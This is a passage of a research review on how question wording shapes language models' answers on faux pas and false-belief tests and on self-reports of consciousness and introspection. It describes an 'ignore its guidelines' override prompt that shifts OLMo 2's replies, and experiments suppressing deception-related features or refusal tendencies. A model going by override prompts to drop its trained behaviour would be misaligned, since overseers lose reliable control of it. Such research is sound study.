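The main character in SimpleToM never knows the hidden fact, and neither does the speaker in the standard faux pas test. A *faux pas* is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone, made by a speaker who doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one story from the children's version of the test, Jill has moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones.

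Four questions follow. The first two ask whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and what it was. The third checks a fact from the story. The last and most important is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is "no", as it is in every other story in the test. The story doesn't state this, so the reader has to infer it, mainly by assuming that a best friend wouldn't be so rude on purpose.

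### Scores on the original question

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave this test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B. It was one of five tests of social understanding in the study. Of the 1,907 human participants, 51 took the faux pas test. Each model went through the stories in 15 separate chats. The researchers collected the GPT models' answers in April 2023 and LLaMA2's that autumn, so the results describe models that are now old.

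On the ten published stories, GPT-4 scored about 40 percentage points below people and GPT-3.5 about 80 points below. LLaMA2 scored about 10 points above people, with a perfect score in all but one chat, so people scored roughly 90% and GPT-3.5 near 10%. The article labels the differences from people's scores "Z", but z statistics that small couldn't produce the p-values beside them. The pattern was much the same on five new stories. The result was surprising because GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other four tests, where LLaMA2 was the weakest model overall.

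Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question and counted anything except "no" as wrong. The GPT models claimed that the speaker knew in only two of 349 replies. In nearly all their errors, they said that the story didn't give enough information.

In the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the researchers also accepted replies that mentioned ignorance as one possibility. The scores rose only slightly, so strict marking doesn't seem to be the main problem. The researchers then tried the test's original rule, which requires all four answers to be right. This lowered people's scores, because some said that a speaker who didn't know had done nothing wrong, but people still did better than both GPT models.

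### Three explanations for "it is unclear"

Strachan and colleagues considered three reasons why GPT-4 might not answer "no":

- *Failure of inference*: the model doesn't work out that Lisa was unaware.
- *Buridan's ass*, named after the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay: the model comes up with both possibilities but can't rank them.
- *Hyperconservatism*: the model ranks ignorance as more likely but doesn't commit to it.

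All three explanations predict low scores on "Did Lisa know?", so the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. A model that can't make the inference should still fail. A model that can't rank the possibilities should say they are equally likely, and a merely cautious model should answer that she probably didn't know.

GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it failed to recognize the faux pas about 9% of the time and needed a follow-up prompt on about 3% of items. Strachan and colleagues concluded that the low scores came from hyperconservatism.

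The result is good evidence against the second explanation, because GPT-4 could have replied that the two possibilities were equally likely. It is weaker evidence against the first, because the new question offers "didn't know" as an option, and a model that hadn't inferred this from the story could still choose it. The models' explanations don't resolve this either, because the most common kind was circular. For example, one explanation was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she commented without realizing that Jill had just bought them.

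The difference in answers may not be purely a wording effect. The story doesn't say whether Lisa knew, so "it is unclear" is literally a correct reply to "Did Lisa know?" Most people take that question as a request for their best guess, and the likelihood version makes the request explicit.

### The referees' objections

In the referee reports, published as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first referee defended GPT-4's caution about a story in which a guest, Uncle Tom, says he dislikes apple pie when his hosts have made him one. The referee found it unclear whether Tom knew the pie was apple, and suggested that he may have thought his hosts knew he disliked it, when in fact they had forgotten. The researchers replied that 78.4% of people had given the expected answer for that story, one of the lowest figures in the test. They replaced it as the article's example with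 the curtains story, where the figure was 92.2%. Some of GPT-4's "unclear" replies may therefore be reasonable, but the referee's point can't explain its low score on the test as a whole.

The second referee objected that the right answers never change, so a biased model could pass. Without a story, GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" when the referee asked whether someone had said something they shouldn't have, or whether it was more likely that a character knew something.

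Strachan and colleagues replied that a bias towards "yes" would have made GPT-4 say that speakers *did* know, which it almost never did. They also explained that a figure in the manuscript had cut off the end of the likelihood question. The full question offers two alternatives, so "yes" doesn't answer it. But they accepted that a bias towards "didn't know" would give a perfect score on the likelihood question and could also explain LLaMA2's success on the original question. GPT-4's perfect score therefore didn't show that it had used the story.

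The same referee doubted that caution was the explanation, since a cautious model should also fail the hinting test, where the reader has to infer a speaker's request from an indirect remark. Strachan and colleagues answered that the hinting test invites speculation, while the faux pas question requires committing to one conclusion. They suggest that the caution comes from training meant to stop GPT models from making things up. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of GPT-4 without that training.

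### Stories in which the speaker knew

The researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each to check for a bias towards "didn't know". In one, Jeremy buys a bright green sports car and parks it in front of his office, and his colleague Sophie arrives. She either calls it the ugliest car she has ever seen, which implies that she doesn't know it is Jeremy's; mentions that her alarm clock broke, which implies nothing either way; or says she'd love to go for a ride after work, which implies that she knows. Every version ends with the likelihood question.

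Each model answered each version of each story 15 times, which makes 90 answers per type of ending. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it was impossible to tell, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 always picked a side. For those two, the article's chi-square statistics, which measure how much the answers differ between two endings, are enough to recover the number of "knew" answers. If these numbers are a and b for two endings, the usual formula (with a correction for small samples) is:

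χ² = 180(|a − b| − 1)² / ((a + b)(180 − a − b))

LLaMA2's published values are 20.20 for the first two endings and 1.80 for the last two. The counts that fit both values are 11, 39 and 49. GPT-3.5's values are 8.44 and 21.50, and the counts that fit them are 14, 32 and 64.

| Answers | Remark implies ignorance | Neutral remark | Remark implies knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, "knew" | 14 of 90 | 32 of 90 | 64 of 90 |
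| LLaMA2, "knew" | 11 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
| GPT-4, "unsure" | 6 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 17 of 90 |
| People, "unsure" | 11 of 303 | 28 of 303 | 0 of 298 |

LLaMA2 answered "knew" significantly more often for neutral remarks than for faux pas. It did so more often still when the remark implied knowledge, but that further increase was not significant. Strachan and colleagues concluded that LLaMA2's superiority on the original test was illusory and might reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance.

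LLaMA2 was biased towards attributing ignorance, but it could also tell the two kinds of remark apart to some extent. If "knew" counts as a hit when the remark implies knowledge and as a false alarm when it implies ignorance, LLaMA2's sensitivity (d') is about 1.28 and its response bias (c) is about 0.53, a moderate lean towards "didn't know". GPT-3.5 was somewhat more sensitive (1.57) and leaned less (0.23). LLaMA2 was slightly better than GPT-3.5 at recognizing ignorance and much worse at recognizing knowledge. The original test contains only ignorant speakers, so it measures only how well a model recognizes ignorance.

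These figures may understate LLaMA2's bias on the original test, because the researchers asked only the likelihood question about the new stories. They did not test how often LLaMA2 would say "no" to "Did Sophie know?" after she asked for a ride.

Answers to the first question, whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, show a stronger bias. LLaMA2 answered "yes" every time, even when Sophie only mentioned her alarm clock. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 71% of the neutral stories and 88% of those in which the speaker seemed to know. The figures for GPT-4 were 15% and 28%, close to people's 19% and 30%. The models answered this question and then the likelihood question in the same reply, so LLaMA2 always stated that the speaker had said something wrong before it judged whether the speaker knew. That may have pushed it towards "didn't know".

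GPT-4's caution is a different kind of response bias. A model that always answers "knew" or "didn't know" needs only one cut-off for the strength of the evidence, but a model that can also reply "unclear" has two, and gives that reply when the evidence falls between them. GPT-4 behaved as if its cut-offs were far apart on the original question and closer together on the likelihood question. Moving the cut-offs closer together can raise the score without any change in sensitivity.

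The gap didn't disappear, though. GPT-4 was unsure about almost half of the neutral stories, where being unsure is reasonable, but only 7% of the faux pas stories. It also gave more "knew" answers when the remark implied knowledge. The question was the same in all three versions, so these differences are the best evidence that the likelihood question didn't simply give the answer away. People were unsure about only 9% of the neutral stories, so they were much more willing than GPT-4 to guess.

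In the new stories, the remarks that imply ignorance are all insulting or critical, and most of those that imply knowledge are friendly. A model could therefore get many of the stories right by answering "didn't know" whenever the remark is rude. A story in which the speaker is rude on purpose would test for this.

### Other versions of the test

An earlier study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023), also tried to stop models from hedging. The researchers first asked ChatGPT an open-ended question about whether someone in each story had said something they shouldn't have. Its replies contained the right answer for 18 of 20 stories, but the researchers rated all 20 as equivocal.

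They then told the model to answer this question and the one about the speaker's knowledge with "yes" or "no", and to give the most probable answer if in doubt. ChatGPT got the knowledge question right for 7 of the 10 faux pas stories and 9 of the 10 control stories, which contain no faux pas. That is far better than GPT-3.5 did on Strachan and colleagues' original question. But ChatGPT answered all four questions correctly for only 3 of the 10 faux pas stories, while children aged 9 to 11 average about 8.

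The control stories also exposed a problem with the second question, "What did they say that they should not have said?", which assumes that someone said something wrong. In the main results, every model except ChatGPT failed it on all ten control stories, often by picking an arbitrary line, even when the model had just answered that nobody said anything wrong. ChatGPT got all ten right, but Shapira and colleagues later found that this was because it could see its earlier answers in the same chat.

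Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023 on the adult version of the faux pas test. They told the models to give the single most likely answer, because in a pilot the models had tended to give several. GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, close to the 95% that an earlier study found for adults. Holl-Etten and colleagues contrast GPT-4's score with the 60% it got in Strachan and colleagues' study.

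The instruction may explain part of the difference, but a lot else changed. Holl-Etten and colleagues used different stories and a later version of GPT-4, and they averaged six questions per story instead of scoring only the one about knowledge. They also didn't mark answers wrong for hedging. Words like "maybe" still appeared in 36% of GPT-4's English answers and 42% of its German ones, so the instruction didn't remove the hedging. Their scores come only from stories that contain a faux pas, so a bias towards "didn't know" would have helped on the question about the speaker's knowledge.

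Models are also reluctant to commit to an answer outside faux pas stories. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists "conservative errors" among the known failures on tests of this kind. In its example, a model replies that the text doesn't say where a character would look for a towel, although the question was about what the character believed.

Newer models do well on related tests. GPT-5 answered every question correctly when de Haan and colleagues gave it the Strange Stories, a test in which it had to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task, one of which was faux pas recognition. On tasks taken from earlier benchmarks, average accuracy was mostly between 90% and 100%.

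However, each question in Tong and colleagues' test has four options, and the model has to reply with a letter. A model that would answer "it is unclear" to an open question has to choose one of the options, as GPT-4 did when asked which was more likely. High scores therefore don't show whether current models would commit to an answer if asked, "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?"

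## Questions put to a model about its own mind

Most people agree on whether the speaker in a faux pas story knew the remark would offend, so a language model's answer can be checked against theirs. There is no such agreement on how a model should answer "Are you conscious?" Developers also train models on how to reply to this question, so wording that names consciousness can prompt the trained reply, while wording that only describes it might not.

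### Where the standard denial comes from

In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with "The short answer? No", and added that it has no feelings or inner life. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) quotes this reply and gives similar ones from other current systems. Comșa thinks these replies very likely result from post-training rather than from the models' own assessments of themselves.

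In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the denial to particular training data in OLMo 2, which was possible because its developers publish the data and the versions of the model saved after each stage. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a text collection similar to OLMo 2's pre-training data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues from the next stage of training. The base model could already write as an AI, but did so mostly when Šekrst asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After training on the dialogues, it spoke as an AI in 31.1% of its answers, up from 1.8%.

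Šekrst then put several versions of the question to the finished model, which has about a billion parameters, and collected 25 answers to each.

| Prompt | Denied | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 |
| The same question, with a one-word answer and no hedging | 15 | 9 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 |
| A researcher claims the model has experiences. Is the researcher right? | 22 | 0 |

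The change between the first two rows is the clearest wording effect, because asking for one word gives no hint about which answer is right. But the third prompt implies that the model would answer differently without its guidelines. Right after the dialogue stage, that prompt had produced only 3 assertions in 25. Later training stages made the model less likely to say it was conscious when asked plainly, but much more likely to say so when told to ignore its guidelines.

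The trained reply also depended on the format. The model asserted a separate set of ten statements about inner life 8.0% of the time when asked plainly. This rose to 32.4% when Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak in a chat.

OLMo 2 almost never expressed uncertainty in the part of each answer that Šekrst saved. Anthropic, by contrast, asks its Claude models in their constitution to express uncertainty about whether they are conscious. Šekrst points out that an "I don't know" from a model trained this way could be as much a product of training as OLMo 2's "no".

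### Fifty-one questions about sentience

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, call a system sentient if there is something it is like to be that system. They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and asked each one about "you", about large language models and about humans. They also wrote a negated version of every question. The questions about humans are a check, because a model that answers "no" to everything would fail them.

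| Model | Humans | Language models | "You" | "You", negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The numbers are average probabilities of "yes". The high values in the last column are also denials, because a "yes" there agrees that the model is *not* conscious. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before it answered. Its average and spread fit a "yes" to 5 of the 51 questions and a "no" to the other 46, so it denied sentience about 90% of the time. On another 82 questions, which were about emotions, no model's average for "you" was above 0.03.

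On 49 questions about senses other than sight, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.71 when the questions were about "you" and 0.00 when they were about language models. Its written reasoning shows that the gap arose because it read "you" as people in general. When asked whether "you can perceive the strength of an odour", it reasoned that humans can and answered "yes". The word "this" in the brain-scan study may have been ambiguous in a similar way, but GPT-3.5 gave no reasoning that would show how it read the word.

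Negation caused errors too. When asked whether it was true that it was not aware, Qwen3-32B reasoned that it couldn't truly be aware, but then answered "no". A researcher who saw only the answer would count it as a claim to be aware.

Kaiser and Enderby also tested whether the models were hiding a different answer. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, using questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. They repeated these questions with an instruction to always say "yes" or always say "no", so the classifiers would learn to identify the right answer even when the model was about to give the wrong one. The most accurate classifier's results matched the models' denials. For the general questions about "you", it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.09 for Qwen3-32B, 0.21 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.10 for GPT-OSS-20B.

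Results from two other classifiers were less clear. When Qwen3-32B agreed that it was not conscious, their average probability of "yes" was below 0.5. Kaiser and Enderby give these classifiers less weight because they were less accurate and their outputs tended to follow the forced answers. When the model was instructed to always say "yes", one classifier's average for the questions about the model rose from about 0.15 to 0.77.

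Kaiser and Enderby trained the best classifier only on questions that the model got right under the ordinary prompt, so the right answer was always the model's usual answer. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect what the model usually says rather than what the model treats as true. If post-training had made denial the usual answer, the classifier could agree with the denial whether or not the model treated it as true.

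Larger Qwen models gave "yes" a lower probability when asked about their own sentience. The average for "you" fell from about 0.47 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.16 at 32 billion. In the Llama family it rose, from about 0.08 at 3 billion parameters to 0.23 at 70 billion. But the smallest Llama model gave "yes" a probability of only about 0.35 even for humans, so it may not have understood the questions.

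### Reports of experience after "focus on focus"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got very different answers from commercial models. They began with a prompt that doesn't mention consciousness, instructing a model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model responded, they asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" in the current state of the interaction, so only the final question named the property they were asking about.

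For comparison, they asked the same question after an opening about the history of Rome, after one that asked for ideas about consciousness, and with no opening at all. They ran each condition 50 times per model and had another language model judge whether each answer reported an experience.

| Model | No opening | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Focus on focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
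| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The final question was always the same, so the difference in answers came from what preceded it. Claude 4 Opus is the best example of a model giving a trained reply when a prompt names a property. It reported an experience every time when nothing came before the question, but only 22% of the time after writing about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that the mention of consciousness triggered a disclaimer the model had learned in training.

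One published example of Claude 4 Opus's answers with no opening, "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience", is hard to reconcile with the 100%. Either the examples are atypical, or the judge counted expressions of doubt as reports of experience.

Berg and colleagues tried five wordings of the opening, and all produced high rates. But all five also tell the model to avoid abstract or third-person explanation. A typical denial, such as "As an AI, I do not have direct subjective experience", is close to that kind of explanation, so a model that followed the instruction would have had trouble giving one. The Roman history opening has no such instruction. Testing the "focus" opening without the instruction would show how much of the effect the instruction causes.

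### Trained script or role-play?

| | Kaiser and Enderby | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | A statement that the model is a language model | The "focus" instruction and the model's response to it |
| The question | Whether "you" have subjective experiences, are conscious and so on | What the "direct subjective experience" is |
| The reply | "Yes" or "no" | Free text, scored by another model |
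| The models | Open models with up to 70 billion parameters | Seven commercial models |

Berg and colleagues argue that developers explicitly train most leading models to disclaim consciousness, so a direct question will often get the disclaimer. Their paper predates Kaiser and Enderby's study, but the argument applies to it too. On this reading, an indirect prompt avoids the trained disclaimer.

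The main evidence comes from a second experiment, on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features and picked out those associated with deception and role-play. After the "focus" opening, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model said "yes" 96% of the time when they suppressed these features and 16% of the time when they strengthened them. If the claims of experience were role-play, strengthening the features should have produced more such claims. Suppressing the features also made the model more truthful on a set of questions about common misconceptions (44% against 20%).

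The question in this experiment names consciousness directly, yet with the "focus" opening, the model said "yes" when the researchers suppressed the features. Without that opening, it never said "yes", whichever way they changed the features. So naming consciousness doesn't always lead to a denial, and suppressing the features wasn't enough by itself to prevent one.

Kaiser and Enderby offer two ways to reconcile the results. The "deception" features may really track compliance with post-training, in which case suppressing them could change what the model treats as true instead of revealing something it was hiding. Or the "focus" opening may create internal states that a plain question doesn't. They plan to apply their classifiers after that opening, which would be a more direct test.

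The experiment also doesn't rule out imitation. A model could write about experience because people do, even if nothing in its internal activity marks the text as a performance. Berg and colleagues list this among their limitations, and Šekrst thinks it is what happens. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 described a human day, with things like walks by a river, so nobody would treat them as reports of the model's own experience.

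*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), a study of 115 models and 4,595 conversations, supports the view that models answer questions about their own minds from a script. DeTure found that models that deny being conscious still tend to choose consciousness-related themes when they pick their own creative prompt, and concludes that the denial affects the words models use rather than the concepts. But models could also choose those themes because they are common in writing about AI.

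Other work shows how closely self-descriptions can follow the prompt, which fits the role-play reading better. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), models examined their own processing and ended on a single word. When the prompt left the question of inner experience open, every final word was experiential, such as "wondering" or "presence". When the prompt included the claim that there was "just processing", 91% of the final words were mechanical. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports a related problem in four newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which rated their own state each time they used a tool. One tool was described as offering a kind of relief, and another was described neutrally. All four models used the "relief" tool more often, by margins ranging from less than half a percentage point for GPT-5.1 to 22 points for Grok 4.

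A model's denial of experience can be a trained script, and the claim that replaces it can be an imitation of human writing, so getting past the script doesn't make the new answer more accurate. Šekrst therefore argues that trained denials and trained claims of experience are equally poor evidence. Researchers would get better evidence by changing an internal state of the model that they had identified independently of its reports, and checking whether the reports change with it.

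### Asking whether the model notices an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept added to their activations. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern that a word such as "bread" produces in the model, then added that pattern to the model's activations while it answered a prompt unrelated to the word. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. Unlike with questions about consciousness, the researcher knows the right answer.

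At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The released Claude models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. The injected concepts didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

Removing the explanation from the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude Opus 4.1 said "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, a d' of about 0.64. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself. A smaller change, inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, made little difference, with detection at 18%. This makes it less likely that the model claimed to detect a thought only as an excuse to mention the injected concept.

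In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the explanation given to an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They inserted the concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking the question. With a prompt much like Lindsey's, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document arguing that models can introspect and explaining how, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

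The document made the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of trial, as well as readier to say "yes". If the probabilities are treated as rates of "yes" answers, d', a measure of how well the model distinguishes the trials, rises from about 0.1 to 2.15, while the bias towards "no" falls from 2.8 to 1.3. The model's intermediate layers also showed a strong difference between the two kinds of trial, which mostly disappeared in the last few layers. Someone reading only the written answers to the shorter prompt would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

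Vaguer wording worked even better. Without any document, asking about an "injected thought" gave 50% balanced accuracy, while asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68%. Adding meaningless filler text to the "salient" version raised accuracy to 84%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning tampering with a model's internals may trigger a trained denial. They cite Macar and colleagues, who found that weakening Gemma 3 27B's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

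But the two questions differ slightly in meaning. If the injection makes a concept salient, a model could report that the concept seems salient without detecting that anything had happened to it. So the higher score is only partly an effect of the wording.

No single prompt was best for every model. The document explaining introspection raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on the "injected thought" question from about 55% to 88.6%, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%. A study of Llama alone would have found that explaining introspection to a model makes it worse at detecting injections.

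A model that correctly reports an injected thought may only have noticed that something was odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart under any wording that had let it pass the simpler test. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude model Lindsey used, which may do better.

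### Comparing answers with the model's own probabilities

Another way to test self-knowledge avoids asking a model to describe itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

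preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also questioned the model about the sentences in eight ways, such as asking which of the two was better English. A model has no obvious reason to hide its answer to such questions, and no standard disclaimer to give instead.

The models were fairly accurate both when asked and when their probabilities were measured, but the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This extends Hu and Levy's finding that asking a model about language gives different results from measuring its probabilities. Models with 70 billion parameters or more were more accurate when asked.

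Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers contain information that only the model has. If they do, the answers should match the model's own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. The researchers found no sign of this, since a model's answers predicted the other model's probabilities about as well as its own.

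*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also found that what models say about themselves is generic. When its researchers replaced "you" with a generic subject throughout the prompt, scores stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, with no reliable difference between wordings. The answers to Kaiser and Enderby's general questions fit this finding, because the models said similar things about "you" and about language models. The answers to their questions about the senses don't fit it, but the models sometimes took "you" in those questions to mean people.

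## Why one wording fails where another succeeds

Someone who gets a question about minds wrong may lack the ability it tests, or may have it but fail to show it on that question. Psychologists call the first a failure of *competence* and the second a failure of *performance*. They have argued for decades about which explains young children's mistakes, and one experiment in that debate changed a single word of the question.

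### Where will she look first?

Three-year-olds usually fail false-belief tasks by naming the object's real location. In 1991, Siegal and Beattie suggested that many of them misunderstand the question. A child could take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean "Where should Sally look to find her marble?" So Siegal and Beattie asked where the character would look *first*.

Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment in Iran and printed the earlier results beside their own in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*. The stories stated both what the character believed and what was true, for example that Maryam thinks her kitten is in the kitchen but it is really in the bathroom. Each child heard two stories, and the table gives the percentage who got both right. Guessing would give 25%.

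| Children | "Where will she look?" | "Where will she look first?" |
|---|---|---|
| Siegal and Beattie, 3-year-olds | 20% | 60% |
| Siegal and Beattie, 4-year-olds | 30% | 65% |
| Yazdi and colleagues, 3-year-olds | 9% | 38% |
| Yazdi and colleagues, 4-year-olds | 43% | 75% |

Children might simply take "first" as a hint that the object's real location is the wrong answer, much as language models did with "thinks". To check, both teams also told stories in which the character was right. Their groups were small, so I have combined the results. Children who heard the ordinary question chose the empty location in 7 of 25 false-belief stories and 1 of 25 true-belief stories. Those who heard "first" chose it in 17 of 21 and 4 of 21. With "first", c falls from 1.17, a strong lean towards the real location, to 0, and d' rises from 1.17 to 1.75, though with so few children the rise in d' could be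 chance. Unlike "thinks", which gave OLMo 2 13B a strong bias, "first" seems mainly to have removed one.

This fits the explanation Yazdi and colleagues favor. People's beliefs are usually true, so a child starts by assuming that Maryam's belief is true and has to suppress that assumption to answer correctly. "First" draws attention to the other location, which makes the assumption easier to suppress.

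Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, reached a different conclusion after pooling 178 studies. Whether the question used "look", "think", "say" or "know" made no reliable difference to how well children did. Mentioning time, as in "look first", helped only the older children. Some other changes helped at every age. For example, telling children that someone had moved the object as a trick would raise a group's score from 50% to about 66%. But even the best combination of changes left the youngest children no better than chance. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes during the preschool years.

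Yazdi and colleagues replied with a study of 22 British children aged 3 years to 3 years 5 months. Only 14% were right about where Sally *thinks* her marble is, but 55% were right about where she will look first. They took this as evidence that even very young children can represent beliefs. However, 55% is about chance on a question with two options, so the result doesn't refute Wellman and colleagues.

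Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, objected that pooling scores tells us nothing new about the mechanisms behind them. Later evidence hasn't settled what those mechanisms are. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, reviewed 102 studies and found a moderate link between passing false-belief tasks and executive function, which includes the ability to suppress a first response. We would expect this link if the demands of the task hold children back, but it also fits other explanations, such as an overlap between the two abilities. A better wording can remove an obstacle or supply part of an understanding that the child lacks, and the scores look the same in both cases.

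### Adults who reject dualism

Adults can also give different answers to direct and indirect questions. In their 2025 study, Berent and Sansiveri asked people to decide quickly whether a word such as "belief" or "smoke" fitted either of two labels, such as "mind" and "airy". People who associate minds with airy things should find this easier with these labels than with "mind" and "solid".

In the last experiment, 28 of the 80 participants had rejected both dualism and an afterlife in a questionnaire. They were still faster and more accurate when "mind" appeared with "airy". But they had rejected dualism only mildly, with an average rating of 2.77 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral.

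The indirect measure also depended on wording. In two earlier experiments, Berent and Sansiveri used "object" and "stuff" instead of "solid" and "airy", and the choice between them made no difference to how people sorted words about the mind. They explain that people think of stuff as material too, and their ratings confirm this. The explanation is reasonable, but a researcher who had tried only "object" and "stuff" would have missed the association.

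A child who passes when the question says "first" has given a correct answer, but an adult who links minds with airiness hasn't revealed a truer opinion than the one in the questionnaire. Berent and Sansiveri compare the association to the disgust people feel at rubber vomit they know is fake. GPT-3.5's low scores for "a thought" may likewise reflect an association with the word.

### What competence could mean for a language model

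Hu and Levy suggest that a language model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction. A person can correct a slip when given more time, but a model always runs the same computation, so Katzir argues that its errors are failures of competence. Hu and Levy answer that a model's errors can disappear when the prompt includes examples or when the model reasons before it answers. Newer models strengthen this reply, because many do much better on questions about beliefs when they reason first.

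Hu and Levy's distinction is harder to apply to minds than to grammar. Researchers compared probabilities directly in the false-belief stories, and the results still depended on whether the story ended with "thinks" or "looks for". For the brain-scan questions, it isn't clear which sentence's probability would measure competence. A model might assign a high probability to "Anger shows up in a brain scan" only because people often write about emotions and brain scans. Berent and Sansiveri's yes/no score is also calculated from probabilities, but of replies to a question, so in Hu and Levy's terms it measures performance.

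### Six causes

The table lists six possible causes of a particular wording's failure. For each, it gives the pattern of answers to expect and a change to the test that would help reveal that cause. More than one cause can affect the same question.

| Cause | Predicted pattern | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't resolve a reference | Answers hardly vary from item to item | Replace the pronoun with what it stands for, and change nothing else |
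| A default answer takes over | The same answer to everything, though the probabilities may still separate the items | Add items that call for the opposite answer |
| A category word brings its own associations | Answers follow the word, whatever the item | Attach the word to items where it doesn't belong |
| A premise is missing | Answers that would be right in a different situation | State the premise, and compare with an irrelevant sentence of the same length |
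| The format adds demands | Errors on every kind of content, worst in weaker models | Keep the content and change how the model has to answer |
| Training has fixed a reply | A stock reply to particular words, which earlier versions of the model don't give | Compare versions from before and after the training |

### The model doesn't resolve a reference

If GPT-3.5 didn't connect "this" with the trait in the previous sentence, then using V5 amounted to asking it the same question 80 times without specifying a trait. That would explain why the answers didn't vary, but not why they were "no", which would still have to come from a default.

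Berent and Sansiveri proposed this cause for V5, but V5 isn't a clear example, because GPT-3.5 did much better with "this" when the text described the scan. GPT-OSS-20B is a clearer example. When asked about smell, it wrongly took "you" to mean people in general, so its answers varied sensibly from question to question, as answers about humans should.

So a misread reference predicts a different pattern from an unresolved one. The model's answers should match those it gives when the mistaken meaning is spelled out. For V5, a researcher could replace "this" with each of its possible meanings (the ability, the fact that John has it, or an episode of using it) and check, trait by trait, which version gets the same answers as the original. If the original gets "no" for every trait, though, every version that also does will match equally well, and the researcher would need the log odds to choose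 between them.

### A default answer takes over

A simple model of a default treats the log odds of "yes" as the sum of two parts:

log odds of "yes" for item i = lean + evidence from item i

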